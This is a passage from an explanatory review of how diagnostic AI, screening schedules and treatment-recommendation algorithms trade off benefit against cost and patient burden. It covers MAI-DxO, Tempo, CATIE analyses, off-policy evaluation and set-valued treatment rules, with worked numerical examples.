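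*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese-language report, retells a case from the paper. A patient had spent months falling and bruising easily, with weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own went through a series of tests for nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

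The researchers added 325 cases of patients admitted through emergency departments. MAI-DxO solved 80.3% of them and physicians 46.8%, so its advantage does not depend on the journal's rarest cases. But every complex case involved a disease, so further testing could always lead to a correct diagnosis, and no healthy person could have a biopsy because of a false alarm. Ordinary clinics see many patients whose symptoms would go away without treatment, so the best amount of testing is probably lower there.

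In the next, prospective test, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will use MAI-DxO alongside their ordinary care, and researchers will compare its assessments with the physicians'. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave no start date, and notes that the benchmark's cost figures do not represent savings observed in a hospital.

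### Dollars in place of burden

Nori and colleagues included cost partly to discourage systems from ordering every scan and biopsy. They defend cost as a proxy for several limits on testing, including invasiveness and the wait for results. The proxy works when expensive tests are also unpleasant, but many expensive tests are not unpleasant.

Suppose a lumbar puncture (drawing fluid from the spine with a needle) and an MRI scan would settle a patient's diagnosis equally well. The invented figures below add a penalty for each day of pain or headache.

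| Test | Price | Days of pain | Total if a day of pain counts as $200 | Total if it counts as $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture | $400 | 2 | **$800** | $2,400 |
| MRI scan | $1,600 | 0 | $1,600 | **$1,600** |

The MRI is the better choice for anyone who would pay more than $600 to avoid a day of pain. A system that compares only prices values a day of pain at zero, so it picks the needle for every patient. Dr. Stewardship's preference for the cheaper of two equivalent tests would lead to the same choice.

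The same error can affect whole policies. A budget could lower the average bill by replacing scans with needle procedures, and the only change in the dollar total would be an improvement. Each visit is counted as $300, whether the patient lives next door or travels for three hours. Waiting a week for a result adds nothing to the total. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system must account for discomfort, risk and delay as well as cost.

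Counting these burdens separately would not be difficult, because the benchmark already records every test and visit. Developers could report the number of invasive procedures, visits and days of waiting next to the dollar figure. They could also set a limit, such as one invasive procedure before a doctor reviews the case.

Cost is useful as a warning sign. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Cheng (2026) reports that across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. Yesil (2026), in *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*, blames defensive over-testing for a gap of this size. The ratio alone cannot establish that over-testing is the cause, since some of the extra tests might have found disease that the physicians missed. It also doesn't show whether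 patients would have more needle sticks or just more expensive scans.

### Repeated blood tests in intensive care

The price of a blood test in intensive care reflects almost none of its burden on patients. Each test is cheap, but staff may draw blood several times a day, which disturbs patients' sleep and contributes to anaemia.

In *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (2019), Li-Fang Cheng, Niranjani Prasad and Barbara Engelhardt used reinforcement learning on past patients' records to decide when to order four common blood tests, including lactate and creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Their reward function scored several factors separately, such as how much new information a test would give, whether it came in time to guide treatment, and what it cost. The method discarded options that did worse on these factors before choosing whether to order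 a test or wait.

The learned policy ordered fewer tests than the clinicians and tended to order them well before patients needed a ventilator or dialysis. These results come from old records, in which the doctors had seen the results of all the tests they ordered, so they cannot show what a doctor would have done without a result that the policy would have skipped, or whether the patient would have been harmed.

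Hospitals can also reduce this burden without ordering fewer tests. In STRATUS, a Canadian trial published in 2023, 25 intensive care units switched to tubes that collect less blood for each test. The main analysis found no significant fall in transfusions, but a secondary analysis with more patients found about ten fewer units of blood transfused per 100 patients. If the small tubes give equally reliable results, they reduce blood loss without losing diagnostic information.

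### When to invite a woman for her next mammogram

Screening repeats the choice between testing and waiting over decades in people who feel well, so nearly all of the burden falls on people who do not have the disease. Many breast screening programmes invite every woman in an age range at the same interval, usually one, two or three years.

Adam Yala and colleagues developed an alternative, Tempo, described in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. It starts with Mirai, a model that estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. A policy uses this estimate to recommend when she should return, from six months to three years later. To compare schedules that the women in the records had not followed, the team trained another model to predict how each woman's risk estimate would have changed between her actual mammograms.

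Tempo's screening policy has two rewards. The first is how much earlier a schedule would have found a cancer than the woman's actual diagnosis, within a limited period before that date. The second is a penalty for each mammogram. Most such systems fix the weights on these rewards before training, so a clinic that wants a different trade-off needs a new policy. Tempo is trained on many weightings at once and takes the weights as an input, so a clinic can raise the penalty for each mammogram and the same policy will recommend longer intervals between them.

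To illustrate these weights with invented numbers, suppose that five of every 1,000 women develop breast cancer in a year, and that a more intensive schedule adds 200 mammograms per 1,000 women and finds those five cancers two months earlier on average. The schedule gains ten months of earlier detection in total, so each month gained requires 20 extra mammograms.

Yala and colleagues trained Tempo on records from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and tested it on other patients there and on women at Emory University in Atlanta, the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. At all four, the policy detected cancer earlier than current schedules for a given number of mammograms. In the Karolinska data, Tempo found cancers earlier than annual screening would have, with about 25% fewer mammograms. In the Boston data, it recommended about as many mammograms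 as annual screening but found cancers about four and a half months earlier.

In earlier tests, Mirai ranked patients by risk about equally well among Black and White women. But good ranking does not guarantee calibration, and if Mirai underestimated risk in one group, Tempo would call those women back too late.

All of these gains are simulated. Earlier detection is also a proxy measure, because finding a slow-growing tumour four months sooner may not change how long the woman lives. It is better not to find a tumour that would never have caused symptoms.

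WISDOM, a randomised trial of risk-based breast screening in the United States, provides prospective evidence, although it did not test Tempo. In the trial, whose results were published in December 2025, about 28,000 women received either annual mammograms or a schedule based on their genes, family history and other risk factors. The risk-based schedules ranged from no screening before the age of 50 to a mammogram or an MRI scan every six months. Risk-based screening did not lead to more cancers at stage IIB or later, which was the trial's main test of safety. But it did not reduce the number of biopsies, as the investigators had hoped it would, and measuring burden only by the number of mammograms would have missed this.

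### Colonoscopies as the unit of burden

The US Preventive Services Task Force, whose advice shapes what American insurers cover, uses a Pareto front when it reviews colorectal cancer screening. Three research groups simulate people's lives under many screening strategies, which differ in the test, the interval, and the ages at which screening starts and stops. They plot the life-years each strategy gains against the number of colonoscopies it requires over a lifetime, including those that follow suspicious results from other tests. The Pareto front, or efficiency frontier, joins the strategies that gain the most life-years for their number of colonoscopies.

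The groups' work for the 2016 recommendations gave these middle estimates per 1,000 people, screened from age 50 to 75 with perfect attendance:

| Strategy | Colonoscopies | Life-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan of the colon every 5 years | 1,743 | 248 |
| Stool test every year | 1,757 | 244 |
| Sigmoidoscopy every 10 years and stool test every year | 2,289 | 256 |
| Colonoscopy every 10 years | 4,049 | 270 |

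Replacing the annual stool test with colonoscopy gains 26 life-years and adds 2,292 colonoscopies, or about 88 for each life-year gained. People may reasonably disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and the Task Force left several strategies open to patients and their doctors.

In this table, the CT scan gains more life-years than the stool test with fewer colonoscopies. But a CT scan of the colon usually requires the same unpleasant bowel preparation as a colonoscopy, and someone scanned every five years from 50 to 75 goes through it up to six times. The stool test requires no preparation unless it is positive. When the modellers counted bowel preparations instead of colonoscopies, the CT strategy no longer looked efficient. They also drew separate frontiers for different kinds of test, because a count of colonoscopies does not include the burden of the other tests.

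For the Task Force's 2021 update, the modellers estimated that starting screening at 45 instead of 50 would gain 22 to 27 life-years per 1,000 people and add 161 to 784 colonoscopies, depending on the strategy. That is at most about 36 extra colonoscopies per life-year gained, far fewer than the 88 for replacing the stool test. The Task Force lowered the starting age to 45.

### Setting thresholds when places are limited

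A screening programme that measures blood in stool samples has to decide how much blood should lead to a colonoscopy. A country's colonoscopy capacity often limits how low it can set this threshold. Linear programming can find the best thresholds under such a limit. It maximises a total subject to constraints, provided that the total and each constrained quantity are sums of the decision variables multiplied by fixed numbers.

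Suppose a programme can perform 800 colonoscopies and may use a high or a low threshold in each of two age groups.

| Age group | Threshold | Colonoscopies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | High | 200 | 10 of 20 |
| Younger | Low | 400 | 14 of 20 |
| Older | High | 300 | 24 of 48 |
| Older | Low | 600 | 36 of 48 |

Let x be the share of the younger group that gets the low threshold and y the share of the older group. With high thresholds for everyone, the programme finds 34 cancers and has 300 colonoscopies left. The problem is then:

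maximise 34 + 4x + 12y

subject to 200x + 300y ≤ 300, with x and y between 0 and 1

Lowering the threshold finds one more cancer per 25 colonoscopies in the older group and one per 50 in the younger group. The best solution is therefore to use the low threshold for all older people and the high one for all younger people, which finds 46 cancers. If both groups had to use the same mix of thresholds, the programme would find between 43 and 44.

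The solution also shows that a small increase in colonoscopy capacity would let the programme find one more cancer for every 50 extra colonoscopies. Officials can compare that gain with the cost of the increase.

This plan finds 75% of cancers in the older group but only 50% in the younger. Officials can add a fairness constraint to the same optimization. If they limit the gap in sensitivity to ten percentage points, the programme applies the low threshold to about 41% of the younger group and 73% of the older, and finds about 44.4 cancers per round of screening, 1.6 fewer than without the limit. Officials can see this loss before they adopt the limit. In practice, the programme would use a threshold between high and low for each group instead of assigning people at random.

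## Treatment rules computed for every weighting of outcomes

Treating a long illness takes a series of decisions, as screening does. A doctor chooses a first drug, sees how the patient responds, and then continues it, changes it or adds another. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules, one for each decision, that map a patient's history to a treatment. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) defines the optimal regime as the one that would give the best average outcome if everyone followed it.

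### Working backwards from the last decision

The best first treatment depends on what doctors will do afterwards, so the standard method, Q-learning, starts with the last decision. It uses patient records to estimate the average final outcome of each treatment for each kind of patient, and picks the treatment with the highest estimate. It then moves back one decision and estimates the value of each earlier treatment, assuming the doctor will choose the best treatment later.

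In this invented example, patients start on drug A or drug B, and a doctor reviews them after three months. Higher scores are better.

| First drug | State at the review | Share of patients (%) | Final score if they stay on it | Final score if they switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Improved | 60 | **80** | 70 |
| A | Not improved | 40 | 40 | **50** |
| B | Improved | 50 | **78** | 70 |
| B | Not improved | 50 | 40 | **62** |

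Assuming the best choice at the review, starting with A scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 points, and starting with B scores 0.5 × 78 + 0.5 × 62 = 70. The best regime is to start with B and switch the patients who have not improved. If nobody switched, A would be the better start, by 64 points to 59.

Patients differ in too many ways to list every case in a table, so Q-learning usually fits a regression model at each decision. Wang and Tom warn that the treatment regime may be wrong if any of these models is wrong, and that simple linear models are often wrong for the earlier decisions.

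The method also needs a single outcome, because each bold figure is a maximum. Suppose a patient who stays on A scores 40 for symptom relief and 70 for avoiding weight gain, while one who switches scores 50 and 30. Neither option scores higher on both outcomes, so the software cannot choose between them and has no value to carry back to the first decision. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) lists seven kinds of method for finding the best regime, all of which require the analyst to name one outcome in advance.

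### The weight at which the advice changes

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2010) computes the best treatment for every possible weighting of two outcomes at once. If an analyst fixed the weights in advance, the patients who use the result might not share them.

Suppose drug X scores 70 for symptom relief and 30 for avoiding weight gain, while drug Y scores 55 and 60. Let δ be the weight on avoiding weight gain, from 0 to 1, so that symptom relief has the weight 1 − δ:

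value of X = 70(1 − δ) + 30δ = 70 − 40δ

value of Y = 55(1 − δ) + 60δ = 55 + 5δ

The two are equal when 15 = 45δ, so the advice switches from X to Y at δ = 1/3. Choosing Y gives up 15 points of symptom relief to gain 30 points on weight. A doctor can therefore tell the patient to take Y if they value a point on the weight scale more than half a point of symptom relief. The team's poster, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, suggests this kind of wording for patients.

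Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) call this "inverse preference elicitation" in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*. The doctor needs to find out only whether the patient's preference weight is above or below one-third, not its exact value. If it is close to one-third, the two drugs are about equally good for that patient, and the choice can depend on the dosing schedule or the price.

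A third drug, Z, with scores of 60 and 42, would not be best at any δ. Lizotte and colleagues call such a drug dominated, using the term more loosely than we did for the alert policies. Z relieves symptoms better than Y and causes less weight gain than X, so it lies in a dent in the front, as policy E did.

To handle earlier decisions, the software keeps the value of the best drug as a function of δ. In this example, the function is a bent line that falls until δ = 1/3 and then rises slightly. To move back one decision, the software averages these bent lines over the states a patient might reach. If half the patients would switch drugs at 1/3 and the other half at 0.6, the average bends at both points. The number of bends grows with each step back but can stay manageable. In simulated trials with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions, the values for the first decision typically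 had about 3,200 bends, compared with a theoretical limit of about 15 million. The calculation took less than seven seconds.

### Antipsychotic drugs in the CATIE trial

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month US trial of drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients were randomly assigned to one of five drugs. If that drug did not work or had unacceptable side effects, they could move to a second phase, where they were randomly assigned a second drug from a list that depended on why they had stopped taking the first.

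The analysis used a symptom scale and body mass index (BMI), both converted to percentiles so that higher was better. The table shows the best drugs at each end of the range of weightings.

| Patients | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only BMI counts | Not best at any weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting treatment | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| First drug did not control symptoms | Clozapine | Any of olanzapine, risperidone and quetiapine (analysed as one option) | None |
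| First drug had intolerable side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms were milder | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

For patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms, clozapine was best unless they gave a very large weight to BMI. But clozapine is much more toxic than the alternatives and requires regular blood tests, and doctors usually keep it as a last resort. Neither scale measures the toxicity or the burden of testing, so the range of weights that favours clozapine is probably too wide.

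Adding a third outcome, quality of life, changed little for patients with average symptoms, because treatments that relieved symptoms tended to improve quality of life too. But with this outcome included, the analysis could no longer rule out any of the five starting drugs for every patient.

A switching point depends on the units, as the weights did in the alert example. With drugs X and Y, multiplying the weight-gain scores by 50 would move the switch from δ = 1/3 to about 0.01. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the BMI scores by 50 to demonstrate this, the drugs kept their order along the scale, but two of the three were best only in tiny ranges near zero. Someone who tested only a few weights could have missed that risperidone was ever the best choice.

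The CATIE analysis did not correct for missing data or measure the uncertainty of its advice. A switching point estimated at 0.6 could actually be at 0.4 or 0.8. Where the evidence is too weak to show which of two drugs is better, a set-valued rule would return both.

### Changing priorities and the price of tests

Lizotte and colleagues' method keeps a patient's weights the same from the first decision to the last, while Zhong and Wang let them change. Their example is a student with epilepsy who lives in a city and accepts a higher risk of seizures, and with it the loss of a driving licence, to think clearly. After moving to the suburbs, the student might accept less clear thinking to lower the risk of seizures and be able to drive.

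Zhong and Wang's method uses a questionnaire at every decision to estimate how each patient weighs efficacy against toxicity, then works backwards through the decisions using those weights. It can compare more than two treatments and produces decision trees that a doctor can read. They have tested it only in simulations, where they know the true preferences.

In *Balancing utility and cost in dynamic treatment regimes*, Chen and Zhang (2025) add the cost of medical tests to the trade-off. Their software also chooses which tests to order before each treatment decision. They applied it to the records of 17,914 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with one decision a day for two days about how much intravenous fluid to give. The six testing options ranged from no tests to a full set every four hours, which cost $2,208 a day.

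The user states how much one extra percentage point of survival is worth. At $10,000, a full day of tests must raise survival by at least 0.22 points to be worthwhile. As the stated value fell from $100,000 to $100, the regime's estimated 90-day survival fell from 85.1% to 82.7%. The calculation assumes that testing affects health only by improving treatment decisions, so it leaves out the harm that frequent blood draws do to patients. Other methods include the risk of treatment in the score or set a limit on that risk. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) offers both versions.

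### One network for all weightings

Computing every switching point exactly becomes difficult with many outcomes, and Lizotte and colleagues worked out the full algorithm for at most three. The usual alternative is to give the model the weights as an input, along with the patient's data. *Multi-objective fitted Q-iteration* (Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli, 2011) presented an early version of this approach, which covers all the weightings in a single training run. Tempo, the mammography policy, also takes its weights as an input.

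Training works because the records list each outcome separately. The software can draw a set of weights at random, score a patient's recorded outcomes with them, and adjust the network's estimate for that patient and those weights. It then reuses the same record with other weights. After training, a clinician can enter any weighting and get a recommendation without retraining the network. But the network only approximates the best policy, and may do so badly at some weightings. It also doesn't list the weights at which its recommendation changes, so a clinician has to find them by trying different weights.

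Another approach stores a small number of separate policies. The method in *Evolving Robust Policy Coverage Sets in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu, 2018) first trains a policy near each extreme of the weights, then tries weightings in between, and stops when new policies bring no further improvement.

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not about medicine, shows the current form of the single network, whose inputs include the weights and the amount of each reward still to be collected. It lists three difficulties with learning from existing records: they cover few of the possible combinations of aims, they contain many poor decisions, and they have few good examples near the Pareto front. Hospital records add a fourth difficulty because a patient's chart rarely states how the doctor weighed survival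 against side effects, whereas the data in that paper include the weights behind each sequence of decisions.

### A test on intensive-care records

Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, compared six methods on two aims, survival and a short stay, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston. Three of the methods take the weights on these aims as an input. The most successful of these three, PEDA DT, models a patient's record as a sequence and predicts the next treatment.

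The other three were trained for a single score with equal weights. BC imitates the clinicians. DDQN is a form of deep Q-learning, the technique used in the skin cancer study. CQL is a more cautious form that lowers its estimates for treatments that are rare in the records.

Bansal and Sharma evaluated these policies without treating any patients with them. They relied on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under another. They used two estimators. Weighted importance sampling averages the results of past patients, giving more weight to those whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Fitted Q-evaluation fits a model to the records to predict the results of following the new policy.

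The table gives the estimated scores at five of the 11 weightings tested. For importance sampling, the number in brackets is the full width of the confidence interval. The widths for fitted Q-evaluation were all 0.003 or less.

| Weight on survival | PEDA DT, importance sampling | CQL, importance sampling | PEDA DT, fitted Q-evaluation | DDQN, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.588 | 0.567 |
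| 0.4 | 0.560 (0.307) | 0.883 (0.017) | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| 0.6 | 0.912 (0.269) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.572 | 0.571 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 (0.532) | 0.883 (0.012) | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| 1 | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.529 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT offers "superior flexibility" compared with the fixed methods. It is more convenient, since one trained model accepts any weights, but their results give much weaker evidence that its policies are better. With all the weight on survival, PEDA DT scores 0.03 higher than CQL under importance sampling, but its confidence interval is about 20 times as wide as that difference. At survival weights from 0.1 to 0.5, it scores below CQL.

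Fitted Q-evaluation ranks PEDA DT first at survival weights from 0.1 to 0.7, but by only 0.001 at the two highest of these weights. At 0.8 and above, DDQN scores higher, even though it was trained for equal weights. A clinician who cares mainly about survival would therefore get a different answer from each estimator.

The scores also suggest that PEDA DT does not adapt fully to the weights. If it found the best policy at every weighting, its score at a survival weight of 0.1 could be at most the weighted average of its scores at the two extremes, 0.1 × 0.529 + 0.9 × 0.588 = 0.582. The reported score is 0.643, so the policy it produces at 0.1 must beat its survival-only policy on survival or its short-stay-only policy on length of stay. A clinician who cared only about that outcome would have got a better policy by entering a survival weight of 0.1.

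Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation are meant to measure the same thing, but they give very different estimates even for BC, the policy that copies the clinicians. For survival alone, the estimates are 0.045 and 0.529 respectively. BC should be the easiest policy to evaluate, so this gap casts doubt on the smaller differences between the other methods. Retraining the fixed methods for each weighting would also have been fairer, and would have shown how much performance a hospital gives up for the convenience of a single model.

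Bansal and Sharma chose length of stay to measure hospital resources, but it measures patient burden poorly. It counts a day on a ventilator the same as a day of quiet recovery. A patient who goes home too early has a short stay but may face more pain, more visits and more work for relatives. Contact days, the measure used in cancer care, would at least count the return visits.

### Why unfamiliar policies are hard to evaluate

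At each decision, importance sampling divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the clinicians would. It multiplies these ratios over the patient's whole stay to get that patient's weight in the average. If the new policy would never have chosen one of the recorded treatments, the weight is zero.

Suppose a policy recommends one treatment every four hours for two days, for a total of 12 decisions. If it agrees with the clinicians 80% of the time, independently at each decision, then about 690 of 10,000 patients received the treatment it recommends at all 12 decisions. If it agrees half the time, only two or three did. The more a policy departs from past practice, the fewer patients there are to judge it by, and the policies with the largest predicted improvements are often the ones that depart most.

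Analysts can soften the rule by pretending that the policy sometimes acts as the clinicians did, as *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) does. This avoids many of the zeros, but the estimate then describes a slightly different policy. The usual check is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate:

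effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports this figure for 500 sepsis patients. It was 500 for the clinicians' behaviour, since every patient counted equally. For a policy learned by a form of Q-learning, it was 1.0 because a single patient carried almost all the weight, so an estimate of that policy's survival rate would depend almost entirely on whether that patient lived.

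Fitted Q-evaluation uses every record, so its confidence intervals are much narrower. But where clinicians never gave a treatment to a certain kind of patient, the model has to extrapolate from other kinds of patients. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) calls any estimate that relies on such extrapolation unreliable. The confidence intervals do not account for this error, so their widths of 0.003 or less in the benchmark are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

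Missing records are another problem. In the data used by *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), about 72% of sepsis patients had incomplete treatment records for the first 48 hours, mostly because they had left intensive care early. Excluding these patients would remove many of those who recovered fastest, which matters especially when a short stay is one of the aims.

The choice of outcome can also make an evaluation misleading. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drug treatment after a stroke in 44,894 Korean patients. The effective sample size was only about 94, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The score combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. On this score, the learned policy appeared to outperform the doctors. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0002) but small, about 0.06 points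 on a seven-level disability scale.

Disability after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and severity also influences which drugs doctors prescribe. Rhee therefore subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on arrival. The apparent gain fell by three-quarters and was no longer significant. With disability after one year as the outcome, it disappeared. The subtraction may have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, and these hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little to improve. Even so, the original result had appeared very robust in a standard check for unmeasured differences between patients.

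Rhee proposes six checks for such studies, including an effective sample size of at least 10% of the number of patients. For a policy that takes weights as an input, researchers would have to repeat this check across the range of weights, because the same model may stay close to past practice at one weighting and depart from it at another. A clinician could then see which weightings the records can support.

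Randomised trials such as CATIE avoid much of this difficulty because the probability of receiving each drug is known and does not depend on how ill the doctor thought the patient was, apart from the reason for leaving the first phase. But trials are small. Among the CATIE patients whose first drug had not worked, too few entered the second phase for that reason to compare all four drugs separately, so Lizotte and colleagues had to combine three of them into one option. Their analysis therefore could not show which of the three a patient worried about weight gain should take.

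## Recommending sets of treatments and setting limits on harm

A rule that covers every weighting still needs a specific weight before it can recommend one treatment, and doctors and patients may be unable to provide that weight. Software can instead return every treatment it cannot rule out, or maximise benefit while keeping harm below a limit. Both approaches still require someone to choose a number in place of the weight.

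### Clinically meaningful margins

A set-valued rule returns all acceptable treatments and leaves the choice among them open. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2018), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, base their rule on clinically meaningful differences, which are those a clinician would change a patient's treatment to obtain, all else being equal. Clinicians can set the smallest meaningful difference for each outcome separately, without having to compare symptoms with weight gain.

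For two treatments and two outcomes, the rule recommends one treatment alone if it is better by at least the margin on one outcome and not worse by the margin or more on the other. Otherwise it recommends both. The invented cases below use a margin of 5 points on each outcome.

| Treatment 1 minus treatment 2, symptom relief | Treatment 1 minus treatment 2, avoiding weight gain | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
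| +8 | −3 | Treatment 1 |
| +3 | −2 | Both |
| +8 | −6 | Both |
| +5 | −4.9 | Treatment 1 |
| +20 | −5 | Both |

The rule returns both treatments when the differences are +3 and −2, because neither matters much, and when they are +8 and −6, because both do. A patient needs to see the estimated outcomes to know which case applies.

The rule also gives odd results near the margins. A gain of 5 for a loss of 4.9 is nearly an even trade, yet it produces a firm recommendation. A gain of 20 for a loss of 5 leaves the choice open, although many patients would gladly accept that trade. The margins can be set without comparing the two outcomes, but applying them still implies a trade-off between the two.

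Laber and colleagues tested the sets on simulated patients with different preferences, assuming that a clinician picks the better treatment from a set 75% of the time. When the outcomes conflicted for many patients, a fixed weighting that was only slightly wrong for a patient could do almost as badly as always picking the worst treatment in the set. When 80% of patients had one clearly better treatment, a clinician who always picked the worst treatment in the set still did better than one who chose correctly 75% of the time without the rule.

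The 75% figure is an assumption, and the value of a set depends on how well people choose from it. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, tested this with people navigating a website. Those who received hints based on sets of good options did better than both people without hints and the computer alone. This suggests that people can add useful judgement, but choosing a link is much simpler than choosing a drug with a patient.

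### Sets for depression and schizophrenia

Laber and colleagues applied their rule to 336 patients from a 12-week trial for chronic depression. Half had taken the drug nefazodone alone, and the rest had combined it with cognitive behavioural therapy, which requires up to two clinic visits a week. The outcomes were depression and physical functioning. The rule recommended only the drug for just five patients. For most of the others, it recommended only the combination. It recommended both options for patients who would gain little from adding therapy, typically those with low scores for sleep and physical role functioning.

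The burden of therapy visits was a reason for asking who needs therapy, but it was not one of the outcomes. Patients offered both options can avoid the visits by choosing the drug alone. For patients offered only the combination, the drug alone might have stayed in the set if the burden of visits had been an outcome.

In the CATIE schizophrenia trial, the team used margins of 5 percentile points for symptoms and for body mass index (BMI). They first analyzed 295 patients in the phase for people whose first drug had caused intolerable side effects. For a typical patient, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better than the other three drugs on symptoms and 8 points worse on BMI. The rule therefore returned all four drugs for every patient. A doctor would learn nothing from the set itself, though the two estimates could still help a patient decide.

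The rule also ignores the uncertainty in its estimates. The standard error of olanzapine's 6.5-point advantage implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 13 points. If the true advantage were 3 points, the rule would remove olanzapine from every patient's set.

Among 56 patients whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms, the set was usually clozapine alone. Only about the leanest quarter had both options in their set, because clozapine was meaningfully worse for their BMI. Neither outcome accounts for clozapine's toxicity or the blood tests it requires, so this group's set is probably too small. The other group's set is too large to be useful.

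### When later choices are still open

Recommending sets of treatments makes sequences of decisions harder to analyse. Q-learning estimates the value of a first treatment by assuming that the doctor will choose the best treatment later, but a set-valued rule may recommend several treatments at the later decision. The first treatment's value then depends on which one the doctor chooses. If 100 patients have two options each at the second decision, doctors could choose their treatments in 2¹⁰⁰ ways.

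Laber and colleagues reduce this number by considering only rules that base the later treatment on whether a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics is above or below a cut-off. In CATIE, this left 61,659 later rules. For each one, the software computes which first treatments to recommend, and the final set includes every treatment recommended at least once. Listing the rules took less than a minute on a laptop.

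For one example patient, some later rules favoured the newer antipsychotics over perphenazine and others allowed either, so the patient's set included both. This method keeps as much choice as possible, but a single unlikely pattern of later decisions is enough to keep a treatment in the set.

*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) extends the approach to any number of treatments and decisions. It also lets preferences change over time, as does Zhong and Wang's later work.

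Lizotte and Laber give an example with four treatments, whose scores on two outcomes are (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). A weighted sum can select only the two extremes. Removing only dominated treatments keeps the moderate (4.9, 4.9) as well. Lizotte and Laber would use a margin to keep (4.6, 4.6) too, because it is nearly as good and might suit a patient who is allergic to the other moderate treatment.

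But comparisons based on margins can be inconsistent. Suppose three treatments score A (60, 42), B (55, 46) and C (50, 50) on two outcomes, with a margin of 5 on each. A rules out B because A is 5 points better on the first outcome and only 4 worse on the second. B rules out C for the same reason. But A does not rule out C, because A is 8 points worse on the second outcome, which exceeds the margin. C is therefore excluded only because of B, which is itself excluded, and C would return to the set if B went out of stock. Lizotte and Laber show that this kind of inconsistency causes problems with more than two decision points, and they modify the rule to remove it.

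On the CATIE data, their method offered more choice than the method based on weights, as intended, but this is not evidence that patients would do better.

### Near-equivalent treatments for one outcome

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, instead start with one outcome, survival, and return a set of treatments that are almost equally good for it. Doctors and patients can then choose by side effects, cost or anything else that the survival score leaves out. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations*, also recommend sets of near-optimal treatments for individual patients.

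Tang and colleagues judge a set by what would happen if the doctor always picked its worst treatment:

worst-case value of the set ≥ (1 − margin) × best achievable value

Checking each treatment on its own would not guarantee this. If each permitted treatment loses at most 5% of the best value when perfect care follows, a doctor who makes the worst permitted choice at 12 decisions in a row could lose 46%. The algorithm therefore also counts the losses from later choices. Its guarantee holds only if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Tang and colleagues' test on sepsis records does not meet these conditions.

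The records covered 20,940 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, the software could recommend any of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). With a margin of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable combination. Off-policy evaluation estimated the value of the sets to be 3% or 8% below that of the single best policy, depending on the estimator. But these estimates assumed that doctors' choices were spread across the set, not that doctors picked the worst option.

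A 5% margin applies to the treatment's value, not to the number of lives. The software scored survival as +100 and death as −100, so a patient with a 90% chance of survival has a value of about 80. The margin allows this to fall to 76, which corresponds to an 88% chance of survival, or two more deaths per 100 such patients. For patients with a 60% chance, it allows only 0.5 more per 100. Below 50%, the best value is negative and the rule allows no alternatives.

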